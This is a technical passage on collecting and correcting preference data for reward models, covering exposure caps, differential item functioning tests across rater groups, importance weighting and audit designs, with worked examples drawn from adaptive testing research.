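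The values of k are also difficult to apply to preference learning because they come from simulations with a fixed pool, whereas a reward model's ranking of pairs changes with each refit. A newer method, described in van der Linden and Choi's *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, may work better here. It makes items ineligible at random, with probabilities that update automatically to keep exposure under the cap.

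The progressive method brings idle items into use by mixing information with chance. Each unused item gets the score

score = (1 − s)R + sI

where s is the fraction of the test completed, I is the item's information, and R is a random number between zero and the highest information of any unused item. The first choice is purely random, and information counts for more as the test goes on. Suppose the best item has an information of 0.25 and a weaker one has 0.10. In a contest between the two, the weaker item wins half the time at the start, 32 per cent of the time a quarter of the way through and 8 per cent of the time at the midpoint. After five eighths of the test, it can't win.

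Eggen compared these methods on the 680-item pool:

| Method | Items used | Highest exposure rate | Average test length | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum information | 226 | 68% | 27.6 | 95.1% |
| Sympson-Hetter, 35% cap | 245 | 35% | 27.9 | 95.8% |
| Progressive | 591 | 56% | 28.0 | 94.4% |
| Both | 604 | 28% | 28.6 | 94.8% |

The differences in correct decisions are small enough to be due to chance. Sympson-Hetter limits how often the most popular items are used, and the progressive method increases the use of underused items, so combining them does both.

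Olea and colleagues tested the progressive method as a remedy for capitalization on chance. At most ability levels, it reduced the proportion of overestimated items by 5 to 10 per cent, with no loss of accuracy. They also tried b-matching, which ignores discrimination and picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the person's estimated ability. This nearly eliminated the overstatement of precision but made the ability estimates much less accurate.

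The a-stratified method instead sorts the pool into layers by discrimination and starts with the lowest, saving the most discriminating items for later. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models*, explain that a highly discriminating item can be nearly useless while the ability estimate is still poor. If an item's difficulty matches the person's ability exactly, it provides 2.25 units of information with discrimination a = 3 and 0.25 with a = 1. If the match is off by 2 units, it provides only 0.02 with a = 3 and 0.10 with a = 1. Using every layer also evens out how often items are used. In Willse's study, both this method and b-matching gave essentially unbiased estimates of information.

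### Repeated prompts and near-duplicate responses

A preference project often asks about each pair only once, so the exposure rate for individual pairs may look low even when many pairs share a prompt, a response or a source model. Two hundred different pairs might come from ten prompts, or from paraphrases of one prompt. One response might appear in dozens of comparisons, as when D-optimal design compares many responses with a single anchor. A selection rule might also keep choosing responses from the same language models, as InfoMax did with small, older ones.

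A developer needs to count how often each prompt, response and source model is used. Near-duplicates also need a shared count, which requires grouping similar texts before selection begins. Otherwise, a selection rule that has reached its limit on one prompt can choose a reworded version of it.

The limit can be simpler than in an exam. Sympson-Hetter uses probabilities because the computer builds each person's test separately. A developer who picks a whole batch from one pool can set a fixed maximum, such as five questions per prompt, and skip any pair that would exceed it. This limit depends only on what the project has already recorded, so it doesn't make the selection non-ignorable.

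### Pairs that stay uncertain

The more persistent problem is a pair that remains uncertain because the model can't learn it. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this problem in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They tested eight adaptive methods with five models on four datasets. The adaptive methods generally did no better than random selection, and some did worse. This held when they varied the size of the starting dataset and when they simplified the task to 20 possible answers.

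To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues tracked how confident a model became in the right answer to each training example, and how much that confidence varied during training. Many of the examples on which confidence stayed low fell into recognisable groups, such as questions that required reading text in the image, needed outside knowledge or had several acceptable answers. The researchers call these collective outliers, because they stand out as groups even when no single example looks odd. The adaptive methods tended to select them. When the researchers removed outliers from the pool, adaptive selection became more efficient.

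Even BALD, the information gain rule, favoured the outliers, although in theory it should stop selecting questions with unpredictable answers. Perhaps when a model can't learn a pattern, different versions of it make different errors, so their disagreement persists. Measuring disagreement instead of entropy may therefore not be enough to avoid outliers like these.

Some of these examples are dated because newer models can read text in images, but any model has limits. For a reward model, the equivalents might be pairs that depend on whether an obscure citation is real, or prompts that omit context a rater would need. Oh and colleagues' later negative result on preference data doesn't settle whether outliers matter there. They acknowledge that it also doesn't settle whether adaptive selection would help models with 70 billion parameters or more. A more direct test would be to remove hard-to-learn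 pairs from a preference pool and see whether adaptive selection improves, as Karamcheti and colleagues did with images.

However, deleting such pairs from a real project would be risky. A pair on which two groups of raters firmly disagree may look like an outlier, and removing it would hide the disagreement. It is safer to cap the number of answers per pair and ask the same raters about a few of these pairs twice. If raters repeat their own answers but differ from one another, the pair divides people. If they often contradict themselves, the pair is probably ambiguous or too close to call.

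### What an exposure log should record

For each question, the log should identify the prompt, both responses, the models that wrote them, the group of near-duplicates and the rater. It should also record the version of the reward model, the predicted probability, the selection score and the pair's chance of being chosen, which is needed for any later reweighting. The log should include pairs that the rule selected but a cap blocked, because they show what the rule would have done without the cap.

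Exposure figures are hard to interpret unless it is clear what they are percentages of. Sharpnack and colleagues count every time the test showed an item of a given type, and report the share that went to the most-used item. For one type, with 3,290 items and 18 questions per test, the highest share was 0.74 per cent. This means that the item appeared in about 13 per cent of tests, 24 times as often as if all items had been used equally.

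A useful summary is the effective number of prompts, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is prompt i's share of the answers. If 1,000 answers come equally from 1,000 prompts, the effective number is 1,000. If instead ten prompts supply 50 answers each and 500 supply one each, the project has used 510 prompts, but the effective number is only 39.

| Figure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Effective number of prompts | Far below the number used, or falling from round to round |
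| Share of the pool never asked about | Much higher in one content region than in others |
| Selection scores recalculated with a new ensemble | Much lower than the scores that got the pairs chosen |
| Disagreement about a group of similar pairs | Hardly falls after repeated answers |

There are no established thresholds for preference data. A developer can get a baseline by drawing the same number of pairs at random from the same pool and calculating the first two figures for that draw.

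### What the limits cost

In Eggen's simulation, combining Sympson-Hetter with the progressive method added one question to an average test of 27.6, or about 4 per cent, and brought nearly 380 more questions into use. Fully random selection did much worse, requiring 33.7 questions and making 91 per cent of decisions correctly. A cap can have greater drawbacks when tests are short, as the simulated physics tests suggested.

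A cap may lose less information than it appears to. Suppose an item's true information is 1, but chance has pushed the estimate up to 1.4. A cap might replace it with an item estimated at 1.12, which looks like a loss of 20 per cent. If the second estimate is accurate, the swap is actually a gain of 12 per cent. But some popular items are chosen often because they really are more informative. In the health questionnaire, items with high discrimination estimates also tended to have large standard errors (a correlation of 0.82), yet penalising the highest estimates for their uncertainty would hardly have changed the ranking.

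Using the whole pool isn't a sensible goal either. Some pairs go unused for good reason, such as those with nearly identical responses, as did the items that were too hard for Eggen's test. Topic shares can also be far from their targets even when the prompts are widely spread, so a cap on reuse doesn't replace topic quotas.

In Eggen's results, the progressive method still used 510 of the 680 items when chance played a part only in the first third of each test, and the average length stayed at 27.6 questions. This suggests that a preference project could begin to limit repetition with few extra comparisons by mixing random pairs into the first third of its budget, then relying on the selection rule with a limit per prompt.

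## Testing whether a comparison works the same way for different groups

Quotas and caps control how many questions people answer about each topic or prompt, but people may still understand the same question differently. Suppose a user wants advice before a committee meeting, and one of two responses recommends tabling a proposal. British raters usually take this to mean bringing the proposal up for discussion, while Americans usually take it to mean postponing it. The two groups may then choose different responses even though they want the same advice. Exam designers routinely screen items for this kind of problem.

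### Differential item functioning

An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups who match on the trait the test measures still have different chances of answering it correctly. Psychometricians distinguish DIF from impact, which is a plain difference between the groups' results. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* explains that impact may simply reflect a true difference in ability.

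In preference learning, the trait could be how much a rater generally favours caution. Suppose that, in both groups, 40 per cent of raters with a weak taste for caution and 80 per cent of those with a strong one choose the more cautious response in a pair. If four fifths of group 1 and one fifth of group 2 have the strong taste, 72 per cent of group 1 and 48 per cent of group 2 will choose the cautious response. The groups differ by 24 points, but the pair has no DIF, because raters with the same taste are equally likely to choose the cautious response in either group.

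*Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) attributes DIF to items that depend on a second trait as well as the intended one. In the tabling example, the second trait is familiarity with British usage.

DIF is uniform if the gap between the groups is the same at every level of the trait. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which checks a physics questionnaire for DIF by gender and race, describes uniform DIF as a constant shift between the two groups' response curves. DIF is non-uniform if the gap changes with the trait. For example, two groups might answer a pair alike when they care little about caution but differently when they care a lot.

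### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is a well-established test for DIF:

1. Choose a reference group and a focal group (the group one is concerned about).
2. Give everyone a score on the trait, and divide them into strata with similar scores.
3. In each stratum, count how many members of each group gave each answer.
4. Combine the strata into a common odds ratio.

If a and b are the reference group's counts for the two answers in a stratum, c and d are the focal group's, and n is the total, the common odds ratio is

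α = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

A ratio of 1 means that matched members of the two groups answer alike on average. The US testing organisation ETS converts the ratio to its own scale:

ETS value = −2.35 ln α

The factor of 2.35 is the standard deviation of ETS's item difficulty scale (4) divided by the constant that relates logistic to normal curves (1.7). A negative value on an exam means that the item is harder for the focal group, but for a comparison pair it means only that the focal group chooses the first response less often than matched members of the reference group.

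Consider a pair that 400 raters have answered, with 100 from each group in each of two strata:

| Stratum | Reference group: A | Reference group: B | Focal group: A | Focal group: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker taste for caution | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Stronger taste for caution | 80 | 20 | 65 | 35 |

The first stratum adds 60 × 60/200 = 18 to the numerator and 40 × 40/200 = 8 to the denominator. The second adds 80 × 35/200 = 14 and 20 × 65/200 = 6.5. The common odds ratio is 32/14.5, or about 2.21, and the ETS value is about −1.86.

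ETS sorts items into three classes, ignoring the sign:

- A, negligible: the value is below 1, or not significantly different from zero.
- B, moderate: the item belongs in neither of the other classes.
- C, large: the value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

A value of 1.86 is in the range for class C. Its standard error is about 0.51, so it is only just significantly greater than 1 on a one-sided 5 per cent test. With half as many raters in every cell, the value would be the same, but the standard error would rise to 0.72 and the pair would be in class B. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines how strict the rules are and how many test takers they require.

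Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* proposes calculating significance as if the sample had contained 100 people.

Testing many items also produces false alarms. A test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 500 of 10,000 pairs even if none had DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when a test flags only about 5 per cent of items, many of the flags may be false. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more real DIF, so the report supports having people review flagged items.

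### Logistic regression

Because the Mantel-Haenszel procedure averages over strata, it can miss non-uniform DIF. If the second stratum in the example had 40 people choosing A in the reference group and 60 in the focal group, the reverse of the first stratum, the common odds ratio would be exactly 1. Logistic regression can detect such a reversal:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

Here p is the probability of choosing A, s is the matching score, and g is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group. β₂ measures a constant gap between the groups, and β₃ measures how the gap changes with the score. The analyst first fits the model with the score alone, then adds the group term, then the interaction. At each step, the analyst doubles the gain in log-likelihood, and the added term is significant at the 5 per cent level if the result exceeds 3.84.

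In the example from the table, adding the group gives 13.7 and adding the interaction gives 0.01, so the DIF is uniform. In the reversed example, the figures are 0 and 16.1.

A related method fits a full model of the test twice, once with the same item parameters for both groups and once with separate ones. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes this likelihood-ratio test alongside the Mantel-Haenszel procedure.

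### How adaptive selection interferes

On a fixed exam, analysts can match people on the number of correct answers. González-Betanzos, Abad and Barrada (2014), in *Fixed item parameter calibration for assessing differential item functioning*, explain that this fails on an adaptive test because the difficulty adjusts to each person, so everyone gets about the same number right. Analysts have to match people on estimated ability instead. But if earlier items had DIF, the estimate may be too low for one group, and the analyst would then be comparing people whose abilities differ.

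Adaptive data are also sparse. *Dependencies in Item-Adaptive CAT Data and Differential Item Functioning Detection* (Kaptur, Kern and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which 5,000 people each answered 25 items from a pool of 200. Only four items had both 1,000 answers and a wide enough spread of ability for the paper's preferred analysis. If the groups differ in ability, they will also see mostly different items, which leaves few shared items for comparing them.

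An item that is harder for one group distorts that group's ability estimates more on a short test. If all items are equally informative, an item that is harder by 0.79 on the log-odds scale, as in the worked example, lowers the group's estimates by about 0.013 on a fixed test of 60 items and 0.053 on an adaptive test of 15. Items that favour different groups may also cancel out on a fixed test, but on an adaptive test this depends on which items each person gets.

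There may be another reason they don't cancel out. The report on false flags, from the testing company ACT, found that highly discriminating items more often favoured white examinees and less discriminating ones more often favoured minority examinees. Selecting items by information tends to pick highly discriminating ones, so it could concentrate DIF in one direction. That pattern may be specific to the exams in the study, and no one has looked for it in preference data.

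In preference learning, an entropy rule may preferentially select pairs with differential item functioning (DIF), because two groups that choose opposite responses produce a nearly even split overall.

Adaptive selection has one advantage here. *The Effect of Adaptive Administration on the Variability of the Mantel-Haenszel Measure* (1997) reports that Mantel-Haenszel estimates vary less when people receive an item adaptively than when they receive it at random. This is probably because odds ratios are most precise when about half of each group answers correctly. With 100 people per group, the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.28 if half of each group answers correctly and 0.47 if 90% do.

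### Simulated tests with DIF

Early results were encouraging. In *A Simulation Study of Methods for Assessing Differential Item Functioning*, Thayer, Wingersky and Zwick (1993) gave each simulated examinee 25 items from a pool of 75, used the answers to estimate the examinee's score on the whole pool, and matched examinees on that estimate. The resulting DIF statistics correlated highly with the true amounts of DIF and with the statistics obtained when every examinee answered all 75 items.

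The method did less well when the model of the answers was wrong. Thayer, Wingersky and Zwick (1994), in *Effect of Rasch Calibration on Ability and DIF Estimation in Computer-Adaptive Tests*, generated answers from a three-parameter model but estimated the items with the simpler Rasch model. The statistics still correlated highly with the true DIF, but they were slightly too small, so the test was less likely to detect extreme cases. The matching was less accurate because the estimated scores were too low, especially for less able examinees. A developer who matches raters on the output of a misspecified reward model could have the same problem.

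Lei, Chen and Yu (2006), in *Comparing Methods of Assessing Differential Item Functioning*, tested new items that they added to an adaptive test but did not use to estimate ability. According to a summary by González-Betanzos and colleagues, only the likelihood-ratio test kept false alarms at an acceptable level in every condition, while logistic regression produced too many when the groups differed in ability.

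González-Betanzos and colleagues developed this approach further. In their simulation, everyone took an adaptive test from a pool of 300 items and then answered the same 23 new ones. They held the parameters of the 300 known items fixed and tested each new item for DIF. This worked for large DIF in large samples. Filling in unanswered items with simulated answers, as Lei and colleagues had recommended, distorted the estimated size of DIF when the groups differed in ability.

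Piromsombat (2014), in *Differential item functioning in computerized adaptive testing*, examined whether ability estimates in an adaptive test can recover from items with differential item functioning (DIF). In 30-item tests with 6, 15 or 24 such items, the estimates partly recovered if the DIF items came early and both their number and the size of their DIF were moderate, because later items corrected some of the error. Otherwise, the estimates did not recover. When many items in the adaptive test had DIF, matching people on their adaptive estimates worked worse for finding DIF in new items than matching them on the number correct or on estimates from a non-adaptive test.

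Kaptur and colleagues argue that analysts should also account for a person's estimated ability when the computer chose the item. Their model groups people by that estimate and gives each group its own baseline. In one dataset with no differential item functioning, ordinary logistic regression wrongly flagged an item that their model did not flag.

However, their larger simulation suggests that this was an ordinary false alarm. Across eight settings without DIF, each repeated 100 times, logistic regression had an average false-alarm rate of 4.6 to 5.0 per cent, as expected from a 5 per cent test, and the new model had a rate of 3.9 to 4.5 per cent. When some items shifted in difficulty, every method raised too many false alarms and detected the shift reliably only on 35-item tests with an exposure cap of 33 per cent. The results with DIF are much less certain because they come from between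 1 and 18 items per setting.

The designs that held up best gave some items to everyone, whatever their earlier answers. A preference project can do the same.

### Matching raters with anchor pairs

Raters have no test score, so the developer needs another measure to match them on. One way to get it is to give every rater the same anchor pairs, in the same form, regardless of their earlier answers. For example, 20 anchor pairs might each contrast a cautious response with a bolder one. A rater's number of cautious choices is then the matching score, and the developer can test any other pair by comparing how raters from different groups with similar scores answer it.

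The anchors need testing too. Analysts commonly check each one against the rest, drop those with DIF and recalculate the scores. But this can't reveal a fault that all the anchors share. If a translation makes every cautious response sound cold, all the scores in that language will fall together, and the result will look like a difference in taste.

Short anchor sets can also make DIF appear where there is none. A high score partly reflects chance, especially for a rater from a group that usually scores low. Suppose two groups differ by 1 on the log-odds scale in their average taste for caution, and the anchor score has a reliability of 0.6. Raters from different groups with the same score will still differ in their taste for caution by about 0.4 on average. That corresponds to an ETS value of 0.94, almost enough for class B. With a reliability of 0.8, the ETS value falls to 0.47.

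Matching raters on an existing values survey would reduce the number of questions needed, but the survey may not work the same way in every country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that value scores from the World Values Survey don't support meaningful comparisons between countries outside advanced post-industrial democracies. This warning applies to the two value dimensions that Zhang and colleagues used. Researchers have found stronger evidence that scores from a shortened version of another survey, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, are comparable across countries.

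The number of answers needed is a bigger obstacle. The worked example used 400 answers for one pair, and detecting a shift of 1 on the ETS scale four times out of five would take roughly 800. Most preference datasets have one answer per pair. Even with ten raters, five from each group, the standard error would be about 3 on the ETS scale.

*Application of an Empirical Bayes Enhancement of Mantel-Haenszel Differential Item Functioning Analysis* (Zwick and Thayer, 2002) studies a version of the procedure for adaptive tests, which can help when samples are small. Empirical Bayes methods pull each estimate towards the average for all items, and pull noisy estimates the furthest. Another option is to test a family of similar pairs together, such as all those in which one response refuses the request. This makes much better use of sparse data, but it can't trace a problem to the wording of one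 response.

### Evidence from people who label text

There appears to be no published DIF analysis of the comparison pairs in a preference dataset. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend such analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), but they mainly test whether people answer consistently. In PRISM, for instance, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They point out that consistency checks can't detect DIF, because people may interpret the question in the same unusual way every time.

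The closest evidence comes from hate speech. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, studied 50,000 social media comments that 10,000 people had rated on ten questions, such as how insulting or violent a comment was. Their model extends the Rasch model to include the rater:

ln(P(rating k)/P(rating k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, α is how reluctant the rater is to give high ratings, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving up to rating k. The team fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, holding the questions' difficulties fixed. The change in a rater's α between the two fits shows whether that person is more sensitive to one kind of comment.

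Among the 4,276 Black and white raters who had seen comments about both races, the typical Black rater's odds of giving a higher rating were 1.42 times as great for comments about Black people as for equally hateful comments about white people. For the typical white rater, the figure was 0.97. Sensitivity also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly by income or education.

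The difference between the two typical raters is about 0.38 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 0.9 on the ETS scale, which would be negligible for a single exam item. But it applies to a whole class of comments, so adding more of them won't average it out. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling the differences bias because there is no agreed right answer to measure them against.

Other studies test measurement invariance, the broader requirement that a measure work the same way across groups. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that patterns in people's answers to questions about hate speech varied with age and personality. This result doesn't show how the groups' beliefs about hate speech differ.

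Language models that replace human raters can differ from one another in a similar way. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people's and language models' overall scores for 5,990 comments had a correlation of 0.92. Yet a joint test of 90 interactions between raters and questions gave a chi-squared value of 500, when chance alone would produce about 90. Some models were therefore unusually strict or lenient on particular questions, which would not show in their overall scores.

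### Faults to repair and disagreements to represent

A flagged pair may contain a fault, such as an ambiguous word or a poor translation, or it may involve something the groups value differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a fault calls for a better question, while a difference in values may call for personalised models. The DIF statistic does not show which is the case, so the developer has to investigate further.

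The most direct check is to rewrite the pair and ask again. If changing "table" to "postpone" in the response about the committee meeting makes the gap between groups disappear, the wording caused it. If two groups disagree about whether an adult should put a parent's wishes first across several differently worded pairs, they probably differ in values. Interviews with a few raters from each group can reveal readings the developer hadn't thought of.

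Logs of what people do while answering may also help. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* uses such logs from a test to build a proxy for the second trait. If matched members of both groups answer alike once the analyst accounts for this proxy, that trait explains the DIF. For raters, the logs might show how long they spent on each response or whether they opened a cited source.

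It isn't always easy to tell a measurement problem from a disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues treat it as a measurement problem when some raters take "helpful" to mean informative, others emotionally supportive and others actionable. A developer could ask about each quality separately, and the groups might then agree on which response is more informative and which is more supportive. But someone would still have to decide how much each quality should count, and the groups may have read "helpful" differently because they disagree about that.

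Most disagreement in preference data probably doesn't come from simple mistakes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30 per cent of examples. Fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were due purely to annotation error. The analysis covers disagreement between individuals rather than groups, so the share due to error could differ for pairs with DIF.

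An exam designer can usually replace a flagged item with another that measures the same ability, but deleting every flagged pair from a preference dataset would remove the disagreements that matter most. Suppose two groups answer 90 pairs alike, but on 10 pairs about family duties, 80 per cent of one group choose a response that only 20 per cent of the other choose. Without those 10 pairs, the groups appear to have identical preferences. The reward model's predictions about family duties will then be based on other topics, and a test set filtered in the same way won't show whether those predictions are inaccurate for one of the groups.

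It is better to repair or remove only the pairs with a confirmed fault, and to keep the rest with the rater's group or identity recorded so that the model can represent the difference. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) train a model that learns a list of numbers for each rater and adds it to its representation of the text. On tweets labelled as offensive or not, this model predicted individual raters' labels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 69.7, compared with 66.8 for a model trained on majority labels and 61.9 for one with a separate output layer for each rater. The researchers explain that separate layers learn too little about people who have labelled few texts, which would also be a problem for raters whom an adaptive rule seldom asks.

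## Correcting and auditing the fitted reward model

After collecting answers, a developer can still use importance weighting, which changes how much each answer counts to correct for over- or under-sampling. This helps mainly when the reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences. Otherwise, it usually just adds noise.

### Weighting the answers

In the earlier brevity example, factual prompts make up 80 per cent of actual use but only half of the data. The unweighted fit puts the value of brevity at −0.17, when a sample that followed actual use would give about +0.50. With 1,000 answers, the correction works like this:

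1. Weight each region by its density ratio, the target share divided by the share of the data. This is 1.6 for factual prompts and 0.4 for emotional ones.
2. Multiply the answers by these weights. About 366 of the 500 factual answers favour the shorter response, and they now count as 585. About 91 of the 500 emotional answers do, and they count as 36.
3. Add up the results. The weighted answers still total 1,000, and 621 of them favour the shorter response.
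4. Refit the model. A share of 62 per cent gives a value of about +0.50.

To fit a reward model with many parameters, the developer multiplies each answer's term in the log-likelihood by its importance weight and maximises the sum as usual.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few answers then have a large influence. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

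Weighting 500 answers by 1.6 and another 500 by 0.4 gives an effective sample size of 1,000² / (500 × 1.6² + 500 × 0.4²) ≈ 735, so the weighted sample is about as informative as 735 equally weighted answers.

Weights correct only for the characteristics used to calculate them. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often a language model's written reasoning is faithful, using only problems that the model solved correctly. The true rate over all problems was 50.7 per cent. Weighting the solved problems by their number of steps gave an estimate of 56.4 per cent, removing only 23 per cent of the error in the unweighted estimate. A more flexible version removed 34 per cent. Similarly, weighting by region restores the balance between regions but doesn't correct for a selection rule that also favours unusual pairs within each region.

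### Pairs that the rule never picks

To correct for selection within regions, a developer needs to know each pair's probability of selection. A rule that always takes the top-scoring pair gives that pair a probability of 1 and every other pair a probability of 0. An importance weight divides by this probability, so it is undefined for the other pairs, which also have no answers to weight. If emotional prompts always score highest, all 1,000 answers will be about emotional prompts, and the fitted value of brevity will be −1.5. Reweighting those answers can't show that people want short replies to factual questions.

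The usual solution is to draw a share e of the questions at random from the target mix and let the rule choose the rest. A kind of pair with a target share of t then makes up at least e × t of the expected data, so its importance weight can't exceed t/(e × t) = 1/e. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers if the rule always prefers emotional prompts:

| Random share e | Factual answers | Weight of a factual answer | Weight of an emotional answer | Effective sample size |
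|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 10 | 0.22 | 124 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 5 | 0.24 | 247 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 2 | 0.33 | 600 |

Weighting individual pairs instead of regions loses even more information. Suppose the pool has 10,000 pairs and e is 0.2. At each step, the top pair has a selection probability of just over 0.8, which gives it a weight of about 1/8,000, while any other pair has a weight of 5. After 1,000 answers, nearly all the weight falls on the 200 or so from randomly selected pairs, so the full correction effectively throws away the answers to the pairs that the rule chose.

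A softer rule avoids this by making high-scoring pairs more likely to be picked, but not certain. This gives up some of the efficiency of adaptive selection to keep the answers usable. For example, if a third of the pool is twice as likely as average to be picked and the rest half as likely, the weights are 0.5 and 2 respectively, and 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of 667.

### Whether weighting helps a neural network

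Most pipelines ask about each pair only once, so the pool shrinks as answers come in. Ordinary importance weights ignore this and give a biased estimate of the model's error. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive two corrections. For answer m out of M, from a pool of N pairs, let q be the probability with which the rule picked that pair at that step. The weights are

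PURE: 1/(Nq) + (M − m)/N

LURE: 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

PURE (plain unbiased risk estimator) gives early answers more weight than late ones, even when selection is random. For four randomly selected answers from a pool of ten, PURE gives the first a weight of 1.3 and the last 0.7, while LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator) gives all four a weight of 1. With ten answers from a pool of 100, LURE gives the first answer a weight of 0.27 if its pair was five times as likely as average to be picked, and 4.64 if it was a fifth as likely.

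Both estimators are unbiased if every remaining pair has some chance of selection. If the rule never selects some pairs, the estimate counts the model's errors on them as zero.

Farquhar and colleagues first fitted a straight line to adaptively chosen points from a curved relationship. With either correction, the line came close to the one they would have got by labelling the whole pool, and it predicted new data better than the uncorrected line. They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The corrections again removed the bias in the estimated error, but the networks trained with them did slightly worse on new images. Tests on pictures of clothing and other versions of the digit task gave similar or neutral results.

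Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel out. Adaptive selection picks unusually hard examples, so the model's error on them is higher than its error in general. A flexible network also overfits, which makes its error on the training data too low. Removing only the first bias can leave the network worse off. A straight line hardly overfits, so it benefits from the correction.

That explanation may be incomplete. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) found that the correction did not help depth uncertainty networks, which overfit little and should therefore have benefited. The paper suggests that the balance between bias and variance explains both results.

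Importance weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights as extreme as 256 to 1 in favour of either animal. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how many test images the network labelled as dogs. A network that can classify every training image correctly doesn't have to trade one mistake against another, so the weight on each mistake makes little difference. Penalising large parameters or stopping training early restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

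Reward models are often trained for only a few passes through the data, so importance weights should affect them more than they affected Byrd and Lipton's fully trained networks. If rater groups answer the same pairs, the effect of weighting by group should also last longer in training than the effect of weighting by region, because a network that doesn't take the rater's identity as input can't fit both groups' answers where they disagree.

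There appears to be no published test of PURE or LURE on a reward model. The closest evidence concerns a different mismatch, in which a language model's responses drift during training away from those that people compared, and the reward model becomes less accurate. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically refit the reward model, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current responses. On a summarising task with a one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat a reference rose from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, as judged by a larger reward model.

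Much of that gain probably came from changing the penalty that keeps the language model close to an earlier version. In a separate single run, ordinary training scored 59.6 per cent, changing only the penalty, with no reweighting, scored 67.5, and the full method scored 71.7. Ackermann and colleagues also had to flatten the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. It seems safer for a developer to prevent large imbalances during data collection than to rely on correcting them afterwards.

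### Designing the audit

Whether or not the developer uses weights, an audit can check what selection did to the reward model. It needs a random slice, which is a part of the budget spent on pairs and raters drawn at random from the target mix. The steps are:

1. Set the slice aside before collection begins, and use it neither for training nor for choosing questions. Prompts in the slice, and near-copies of them, should not appear in the training data.
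2. Collect a second random set of the same size as the adaptive training set, and train a control model on it with the same settings.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the slice by rater group, content region and preference dimension.
4. Compare the signs and sizes of their fitted weights.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

The control set doubles the number of training answers to collect. A smaller version compares the first 2,000 answers to adaptively chosen queries with 2,000 answers to randomly chosen ones, but it can miss problems that develop later.

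Without a control, the developer can't tell whether selection caused a gap between groups, because reward models show such gaps for other reasons too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a safety reward model on questions about social stereotypes. The model scored the correct answer highest on 33 to 55 per cent of questions, depending on the nationality in the question. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared average rewards for eight groups and found significant differences between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of groups in every reward model tested.

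Suppose the control model is 72 per cent accurate for group A and 67 per cent for group B, while the adaptive model is 74 per cent accurate for A and 64 per cent for B. The control model has a five-point gap, so half of the adaptive model's ten-point gap was present without adaptive selection.

The slice has to be random because group-by-group results on selected data are hard to interpret. If the selection rule picks harder pairs for group B, a test on those pairs will make the model look worse for B even if it serves both groups equally well. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that such comparisons may be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how selection worked.

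Accuracy can also miss large changes in what the model rewards. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* compares selection rules at equal budgets on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The paper measures regret, or how much the responses favoured by the fitted model differ from those favoured by a reference model of people's preferences. Language-model judges supplied most of the new labels.

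| Selection | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new answers | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |

Entropy selection lowered accuracy by only about one point compared with random selection, but it nearly tripled the regret and left the model worse than it was before it received any new answers. D-optimal selection halved the regret without changing the accuracy. An audit should therefore check which responses the model picks as well as its accuracy. Zhao and Jun do this by having each reward model choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, with two other reward models as judges and 50 random seeds.

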